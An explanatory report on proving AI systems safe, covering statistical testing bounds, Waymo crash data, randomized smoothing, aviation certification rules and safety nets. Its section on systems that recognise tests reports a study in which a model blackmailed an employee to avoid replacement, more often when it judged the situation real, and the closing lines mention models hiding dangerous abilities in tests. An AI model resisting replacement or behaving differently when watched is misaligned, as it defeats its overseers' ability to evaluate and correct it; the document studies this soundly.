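Safety is easier to test statistically in road traffic, because human drivers crash often enough to set a measurable standard. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, used American crash rates for 2013 to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against that standard.

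| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

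A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance given for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has passed all three distances for injuries and come close to the shortest one for deaths. In September 2026 it published data on more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

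This largely settles the statistical question for injuries. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The numbers for serious crashes are much smaller. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three where 58 were expected. Three crashes are compatible with a true average of almost eight, so the reduction could be 87% instead of 95%, which would still be large.

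The effect on deaths is still unsettled because Waymo, according to Clubic, doesn't yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only if the fleet had no fatal crashes, and a single one raises the requirement to about 435 million. At the recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement, although a much larger improvement could be shown far sooner.

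These are Waymo's own calculations, and comparing its cars with human drivers takes more than counting crashes. The figures leave out motorways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the cities have almost no snow and that the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Clubic gives this correction as 32%, and without it the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. A human-driven car also always has someone in it who could be hurt, while nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

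The best outside check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers. It covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost exactly the company's figure. Clubic reports that the institute also found 68% fewer crashes overall, but a crash rate in Austin 4% above that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

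The fleet data therefore show that a developer can demonstrate a low injury rate by operating its cars. They don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a developer could demonstrate before exposing the public to them.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound of 3/n holds only if the tests match the operational profile. Suppose fog makes up 1% of approaches and a runway detector fails in a tenth of them. Fog alone then causes one failure in a thousand approaches. A suite of 2,995 tests drawn in proportion would include about 30 in fog, but a suite recorded in summer might include none and so miss the problem. Waymo's total has the same weakness. By March 2026, Phoenix had contributed 80.6 million miles and Atlanta 5.4 million, according to Waymo, so the overall rate is weak evidence for a city the company has just entered.

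The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records thousands of frames during one approach, but they show the same runway in the same light. Because a network that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next, the approach is closer to a single test than to thousands.

Every test needs a reliable oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures, the true limit is 6/n. If it mislabels one image in a hundred, it will report about 30 false failures in 2,995 tests, far more than the three real ones expected from a network at the permitted limit. On the road, crash reports serve as the oracle, and the count depends on which events must be reported. Federal rules define a crash as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Infobae reports 797 such crashes for Waymo in six months.

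Finally, the system and its use must stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an exchange about the RAND report in which Strigini makes this assumption explicit. Waymo's miles date back to 2019, and the company has since changed its software, vehicles and cities, so its rate is an average over systems some of which no longer exist. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure. Retraining is a more drastic repair, since it can change almost every weight, so a developer who retrains after 2,000 tests can't simply add later tests to that total.

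### Looking where failures are likely

A tester who can guess where the failures are needs fewer tests. Importance sampling draws more inputs from the suspicious region and corrects for having done so. Each failure counts with the weight

(probability of the input in service) ÷ (probability of the input in the test plan)

In the small network at distance 0.114, all failures lie in the corner where x₁ is above 0.112 and x₂ is below 0.9. That corner makes up 0.215% of the region. If the tester draws every input from the corner, about 21% of the tests fail, and multiplying the two percentages gives the correct failure rate for the whole region, 0.046%. A few hundred tests are enough for a good estimate, whereas uniform sampling would need thousands to find a handful of failures.

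In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the test results so far and use it to choose the next test, either to explore, to locate the boundary of the failure region or to sample inside it. They report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer tests, and say that the method is supplementing the FAA certification process for the learned components of a cargo aircraft. These gains depend on the fitted model. If the model misses a second failure region, the tester may never sample there, and the estimate will be too low.

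Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, use local robustness instead. Their model combines it with the operational profile in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from operational data the probability that an input in service falls in each cell.
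3. Estimate the share of each cell that the network mislabels.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

In symbols, the probability of misclassifying the next input is

Σ (probability of cell i) × (mislabelled share of cell i)

Suppose 99% of the small network's inputs in service fall within 0.1 of (0, 1), and the other 1% are spread evenly over the rest of the region within 0.2. A proof shows that the network makes no errors within 0.1, but the network mislabels 57% of the rest of the region. Calculating the failure rate requires both the proof and this operational profile, and gives 0.01 × 0.57, or 0.57%.

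The second step is the difficult one. With two input variables, a few thousand observations show where the data lie, but an image has so many dimensions that almost every cell will be empty, and any estimate of a cell's probability depends on a smoothing assumption. The usual remedy is to compress images into a few features and divide up the feature space, but the argument then also depends on the compression network. The model can also establish the very low failure rates that direct testing can't reach only if both sets of estimates are extremely accurate.

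### Counting earlier evidence without overcounting it

An applicant usually has evidence besides the tests, such as proofs of some properties, a careful development process or experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can take this into account, but Littlewood and Strigini show that even a good record is weak evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten projects.

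It is also easy to choose a prior that produces the desired answer. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this by asking for only a small part of the prior belief and assuming the worst about the rest. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, study this kind of assessment for autonomous vehicles. In a simple version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is at most some ambitious goal g. The claim to be supported is a weaker limit p. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts all of θ exactly at g and everything else just above p. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is therefore at least

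θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For example, the goal might be a failure probability of one in 10,000 and the claim one in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal reaches 95% confidence in the claim after 830 tests without failure, compared with 2,995 in the classical calculation. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed under this rule. Claims of at most one failure in a billion hours remain impractical to test, because even an assessor with 90% confidence in a goal ten times stricter needs 830 million hours without failure.

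The argument now depends on whether 90% is justified. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are extremely improbable often turn out to be wrong. A proof can raise θ, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that it may contain errors or rest on an inaccurate model.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random tests to establish a property of every input in a region. It replaces the network with a smoothed version. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to x many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

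Let P be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the most common label. If someone moves x by an L2 distance of r, this probability can fall, but the clouds of noisy copies around the old and the new input overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label can't change while this is above one half, so the smoothed classifier is robust at every distance below

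R = σ × Φ⁻¹(P)

Nobody can calculate P exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling and uses a lower Clopper-Pearson limit in the formula. Suppose σ is 0.05 and the small network gives label 2 to 9,942 of 10,000 noisy copies of (0, 1). At 99.9% confidence, P is at least 0.9914, which gives an R of about 0.119. This is less than the true distance to the other label, 0.126, because the lower limit allows for sampling error.

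This method falls between proof and testing. If the limit on P is correct, the guarantee holds for every input within the radius, including those an attacker would choose. The only statistical doubt is whether the sample was unlucky, which happens with a probability of at most 0.1% for each input here. The method needs no access to the weights and works for networks of any size.

However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the product has to run the network many times for each decision. The radius also grows very slowly with the number of samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, R is only 3.8σ. Raising σ can increase R, but it also obscures the image and reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical image,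 a change of that size is about a third of one brightness step.

### "Bounding the Black Box"

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing approval of high-risk AI on statistical evidence. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on a lens. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the failure rate is below δ. Separating these steps is a good idea because how much risk to accept is a political choice that an engineer shouldn't make silently.

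RoMA adds random disturbances to one input and, for each result, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if not, tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would cross a failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

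Earlier studies provide the main evidence. On the small aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, RoMA's probability estimates were within one percentage point of exact counts, and RoMA took under 16 minutes while exact counting took hours. On a language model given text with random typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 points, even though the scores were not normally distributed.

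These errors are small for a failure rate of 5%. But Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system with δ set at one in a billion per hour, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as that. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary sample in advance, but they don't give the number. For a margin m at 99% confidence, it is

n = ln(100) ÷ (2m²)

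With 10,000 images, m is 1.5 percentage points. Reducing m to one in a billion would require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second, and RoMA runs the network many times per image. The simple zero-failure rule would need only 4.6 billion tests. The example also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour, although a camera may take tens of thousands of pictures in an hour. The paper reports no measured failure rate for the braking system, so the case study illustrates a procedure but doesn't certify the system.

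The normal curve can't establish a failure probability of one in a billion. That probability lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of a few thousand has no points, so the normality check can't detect a deviation there. Such an extrapolation would fail on the small network, whose margin drops sharply once neuron q switches on. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic region and that the formal guarantee doesn't hold when the scores aren't normally distributed. gRoMA also examines only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so its failure rate excludes mistakes on undisturbed images.

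Their case against formal verification is partly fair. They argue that it needs the network's weights, which is true and matters when a manufacturer buys a closed model, though a manufacturer that trained its own network has them. They also argue that it can't handle more than a few thousand neurons because the problem is NP-complete. As a general limit, this is out of date, because α,β-CROWN has proved properties of VGG-16, which has over 13 million ReLUs. They also overlook a difference in what the methods establish. RoMA estimates how often random disturbances cause an error, while a verifier determines whether any disturbance can. The error rate may be more useful for scratches and sensor noise, but a low rate gives no protection against someone who searches for a disturbance that causes an error.

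### When the system can recognise a test

All these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A fixed image classifier does so if the test images are like those it receives in use. A language model may behave differently, because test inputs often contain signs that the situation is artificial, and these can influence its answer.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected transcripts of both and asked models to classify them. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

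A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that this was a test. This is a correlation, and the runs may have differed in other ways. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert misbehaviour in the models they studied.

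The effect on the failure bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and never fails on those. If it fails with probability p when it doesn't recognise a test, the tester observes a rate of (1 − d)p. A clean run of n tests therefore shows only that

p ≤ 3 ÷ [n(1 − d)]

With 2,995 tests and d = 0.9, the limit rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. As d approaches 1, the tests stop limiting p, however many are run. The tester would need a reliable estimate of d. The transcript experiments don't provide one, because a model's answer to a direct question may not match what influences its behaviour during a task.

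More realistic tests and replayed requests from real users both lower d. Data from actual operation, such as those from Waymo's fleet, avoid the problem most directly, but they can be collected only after the system has begun to affect people.

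## Certification attempts and the rules regulators apply

Waymo could collect its crash statistics only because regulators had already let its cars onto public roads. An authority that has to decide before deployment needs rules about which evidence is enough. For neural networks, most of these rules are still drafts, and the most detailed drafts are in aviation.

### Proofs under the current avionics rules

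Aviation rules already let an applicant replace some tests of ordinary software with proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, gives credit for a proof that a program meets a requirement if the applicant justifies that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. The applicant must still run tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about code doesn't show how the code and the hardware work together.

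Two of these conditions are hard to meet for neural networks. A verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic may be wrong about the network the aircraft runs, because that network's calculations are rounded. The requirement must also be written as a formula, and nobody can write one for "detect the runway".

DO-178C also requires developers to qualify any tool, including a verifier, if they rely on its output without checking it. Qualifying a tool means showing that it works reliably. EASA supports a similar principle for AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is a practical reason to want verifiers that produce checkable certificates, because the developer might then have to qualify only the small program that checks them.

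### What EASA asks for

Aviation ranks software by the worst consequence of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only applications with no machine-learning component at level A or B. The network must also have learned from labelled examples before it enters service. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which will have to meet these rules.

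EASA separately sorts applications by the role of the human. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person who oversees it, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention. The 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. It isn't law, but EASA already applies its objectives to individual projects through special conditions. The main ones for testing are these:

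| Objective | What the applicant must supply |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Requirements for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and checks that the data meet them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Performance measures, and results on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data |
| LM-06 | Evidence that converting the model for the aircraft's computer did not degrade it |
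| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verification against the requirements, first of the trained model and then of the installed one |

Neuron coverage is not among them. Bezzecchi and colleagues dismiss structural coverage because a single test can reach 100%. This is true of code coverage but not of criteria that record which neurons are active. The problem with those criteria is that they are only weakly linked to faults. The question is also less urgent because of the limit to levels C and D. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, which almost any input achieves, and no structural coverage at level D. EASA instead wants the data to cover the system's operating conditions.

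The objective that causes most trouble is LM-04. Learning theory offers several limits on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. In one of the simplest, a network with k weights of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32k) forms. After training on n independent examples, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√[(32k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

For a network with a million weights, the formula requires about 110 billion examples to limit the gap to one percentage point. A fresh test set gives an equally tight limit, at 95% confidence, with about 15,000, because it has to allow for only one network, while the formula allows for every network that training might have produced. Sharper formulas exist, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA acknowledges such bounds are usually too loose for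 large networks. EASA's newest draft splits the objective into a limit derived in advance and a check on the finished model.

MLEAP, a two-year research project managed by EASA, looked for practical ways to meet objectives like this one. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. For robustness, EASA wants evidence that the model tolerates small disturbances and adverse conditions, but it does not prescribe a method. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis, run-time monitors and automatically generated tests among the methods EASA is considering. An applicant could use all three rather than choose between proof and testing.

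Binding rules are not imminent. EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper for comment. It adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

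### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started with individual projects, and its 2024 roadmap contains no detailed certification rules. In it, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes where these are adequate. The agency settles the remaining questions through issue papers, in which it agrees with an applicant on how to show compliance. The roadmap separates "learned" systems, whose weights are frozen, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA will first approve learned systems, preferably in functions where a failure would do little harm.

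Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has told manufacturers which characteristics of a trained model they will need to set requirements for:

- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- what it does inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input is disturbed
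- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

A verifier could help with the fifth item on the FAA's list, because a robustness proof bounds how much disturbances can change the output. Estimating the expected error requires statistical testing. Testing and formal verification are therefore both useful for the FAA's list, although it doesn't specify which method to use for which item.

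The FAA also objects that the standard now in preparation emphasises how developers build a model more than what the finished model does. The objection is reasonable because a developer can follow every step and still produce a bad network. But evidence about the finished model comes mostly from test data, and only records of how engineers collected those data can show whether they left out conditions such as fog.

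*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### The joint standard

American and European authorities both accept DO-178C, so a manufacturer can do most of the software certification work once for both. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, want the same for machine learning. Their joint document will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America.

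The ED-324 standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report from June 2026 still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EASA had worried that the standard would not be ready in time for the agency's own rulemaking.

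The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Its companion documents will take longer. EUROCAE was aiming to publish supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers break requirements down on one side and verify the assembled parts on the other. The draft uses a W-shaped process made of two Vs. In the first, developers define requirements for the model, collect data, train the network and verify the result. In the second, they implement the trained model in software or hardware under the existing standards and verify the implementation.

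The developer has to show that the installed model keeps the performance of the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers can complete this check only after integrating the model into the larger system, because tests of individual pieces of software don't show whether the whole still matches the original. The check partly addresses the problem that a proof about a trained network may not hold for the installed one.

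### What applicants have shown

Much of this vocabulary comes from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* credits the study with defining "learning assurance". The first report, in 2020, used a runway-detecting camera system as its example, and a second, in 2021, covered the detection of other aircraft. The reports set out what evidence a developer would need but did not approve a product.

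Daedalean then sought approval for a traffic-detection system that uses cameras to spot other aircraft and alerts the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that the company had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, to install the system in helicopters. In a second article, AIN (2025) reported that both the helicopter version and a fixed-wing version are to be certified at level C. According to AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, the fixed-wing version adds to existing collision-avoidance equipment and looks for things like birds, gliders and parachutes. If the system misses a glider, the pilot still has the same means of avoiding the glider that pilots have today.

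Forecasts of the first approval have been optimistic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant it by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought the first approval might go to a system that warns pilots they are about to overrun the runway, followed by one that detects traffic. AOPA wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. In September 2026 EASA still said the industry was exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

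Collins Aerospace has a narrow approval in the United States. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an altitude to the pilot, using a small network instead of an algorithm that needs more computation. A failure would have only minor consequences, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating domain, its data and its training. The FAA approved an issue paper that explains how such evidence can show compliance for several types of equipment.

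The FAA thus approved a method of showing compliance, not a product that contains the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that machine learning can be certified under existing processes, but an agreed method is not enough to support that conclusion. Collins could also check its network's outputs unusually easily because the old algorithm can supply a reference answer for any test input, whereas a developer of a runway detector has no such algorithm.

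Collins and EASA also studied formal methods in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. The project's network uses a series of condition readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The team used verifiers to check that small disturbances in the readings would change the estimate only slightly, and that signs of faster wear would never lengthen the predicted life. The second property, called monotonicity, is based on how bearings wear out, so it is stronger evidence of correct behaviour than the first, which is a robustness bound.

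Even so, a network whose estimates are all 100 hours too high could satisfy both properties. The developer would still need data from real bearings to show that the estimates are accurate, so formal methods here add to testing but can't replace it.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid the problem of missing requirements by choosing a task for which a complete reference exists. ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, uses a table that scores every possible piece of advice in each situation. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table but makes mistakes, which are corrected by a second, smaller table called a safety net.

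The researchers built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

1. Train networks on every entry in the reference table. The developers hold no data back, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. Run the networks at every point of the grid on which the table is defined, and compare their advice with the table's.
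3. Save each point where they differ, with the correct advice, in the correction table.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the correction table, use the saved advice. Otherwise, run the network.

Each HCAS network takes the distance to the other aircraft (32 values), its bearing (41) and its relative heading (41), which makes 53,792 grid points. Separate networks cover eight values of the time to closest approach and five possibilities for the previous advice.

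| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the correction table, each system agrees with its reference at every grid point, about 39 million in all. An answer takes less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, well within the one second between ACAS X updates. Christensen and colleagues argue that this complete check satisfies LM-04 because there are no new inputs on which the system could do worse. They argue that it also satisfies LM-10 and IMP-11 because it verifies the system against its full specification.

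The small network shows why the guarantee depends on the rounding in step 4. Both inputs must stay between 0 and 1, so on a grid with intervals of 0.1, the only points within 0.2 of (0, 1) are the nine with x₁ equal to 0, 0.1 or 0.2 and x₂ equal to 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Suppose the reference gives label 2 at all nine. The network is wrong at (0.2, 0.8), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 1), so these three go into the correction table. At (0.14, 0.9), between grid points, the network by itself gives the wrong label, with outputs of 12.38 and 5.38. The safety net gives the right label because it first rounds the input to (0.1, 0.9), where the network is right.

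Rounding works well if the correct advice is the same between neighbouring grid points. Where the advice changes from "turn left" to "turn right", rounding can shift the point of change by up to half a grid step. The original systems interpolate between entries, so the safety net can give different advice even though it matches every table entry.

The results also suggest that these systems may not need a network. Since the network only receives grid points, a developer could store the correct advice for every point in a fixed order, using one byte each. That would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either safety net. The comparison with the 4 GiB table is misleading because that table covers far more situations and stores scores for every option.

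Christensen and colleagues estimate that packing the correction table more tightly would shrink the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB, making it smaller than the plain list. They also acknowledge that HCAS and VCAS are reduced versions of ACAS Xu; HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Covering the full operating range would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu. Compression would be valuable at that size, but only if the networks still got almost every point right, which nobody has shown.

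An earlier safety net, by Damour and colleagues (2021), used proof to cover the space between grid points. They divided a reduced version of the ACAS Xu inputs into 304,000 boxes and ran a fast incomplete verifier on each. If it could not show that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout a box, they tried Reluplex and another complete verifier. They put the boxes that remained unproved into the correction table. This is a good use of incomplete verification, because a failed proof takes up some memory but leaves no gap in the guarantee. The method also combines proof with architecture, whereas the newer one relies on exhaustive testing and rounding.

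Neither version works for a camera system, because there is no table of correct answers for all possible images. "Correct" here means in agreement with the reference table, so if the table contains bad advice for some situation, the safety net will reproduce it.

### Monitoring in service

A run-time monitor checks a network while it operates and switches to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person, when it detects a problem. The monitor may check whether the input belongs to the operating domain or whether the output is plausible.

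Monitoring can be combined with a proof. In the example from the previous section, the small network mislabels 0.57% of all inputs, but a proof rules out errors within 0.1 of (0, 1), where 99% of inputs fall. If a monitor lets the network answer only inside that region, the network makes no errors, and the fallback handles the other 1% of inputs. The developer then needs evidence about how the fallback performs on that 1%.

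For images, nobody can draw such a region around all the safe inputs. A monitor has to estimate whether an image resembles the training data, using a measure such as surprise, so it will miss some dangerous images and reject some harmless ones. Both error rates need testing. A pilot who receives too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

EASA asks authorities to find out how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. If the pilot is the fallback, the applicant must show that the pilot will notice the warning and have time to act.

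According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA won't lower the level of assurance required for a neural network just because the network is one part of a larger system. In a design like the landing system of Durand and colleagues, other equipment can reduce the harm the network does, but the developer must still meet every objective for the level assigned to the network.

### Road vehicles and general standards

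The car safety standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as low sun dazzling a camera that is working as designed. Most of a neural network's mistakes are of the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for an assurance case that brings together evidence about data, training, testing, the design of the surrounding system and monitoring in service. It sets no general limit on errors, so the manufacturer has to choose a limit for each function and justify it.

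ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, including how to state the property to be proved and the range of inputs for which it should hold. It sets no minimum level of robustness, so a product can't pass or fail by it alone. The first part of the series covers statistical, empirical and formal methods.

The aviation committee has borrowed from this wider field. Bezzecchi and colleagues say it considered AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building assurance cases for machine learning, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products.

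### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment before putting them on the market, showing that they meet requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

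Levy and Perl criticise the Act for demanding proof of acceptable risk without setting a numerical limit. They also cite legal research showing that providers largely assess themselves. Their criticism of the missing limit applies to each product category, although a single number would make little sense for all high-risk systems, since a wrong hiring decision and a missed pedestrian have little in common. Without a limit for emergency braking, for example, neither a robustness proof nor a test result can show that a braking system is good enough.

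The Act affects aircraft and cars indirectly, by obliging the EU to take the Act's requirements into account in the rules for those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this obligation. The aviation rules may end up more specific than the Act, because an aircraft's safety assessment already assigns a tolerable failure rate to each function.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems now propose assurance cases of their own, usually called safety cases, as OpenAI did in September 2026. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments such a case could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy despite having dangerous abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which testers look for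 dangerous abilities, try to defeat the safeguards and study how the model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. Formal proofs about the network play almost no part, because nobody can state the relevant properties as formulas. The first argument is the easiest to test, but failing to find a dangerous ability is good evidence only if the testers searched hard enough and the model didn't recognise the test and hold back.
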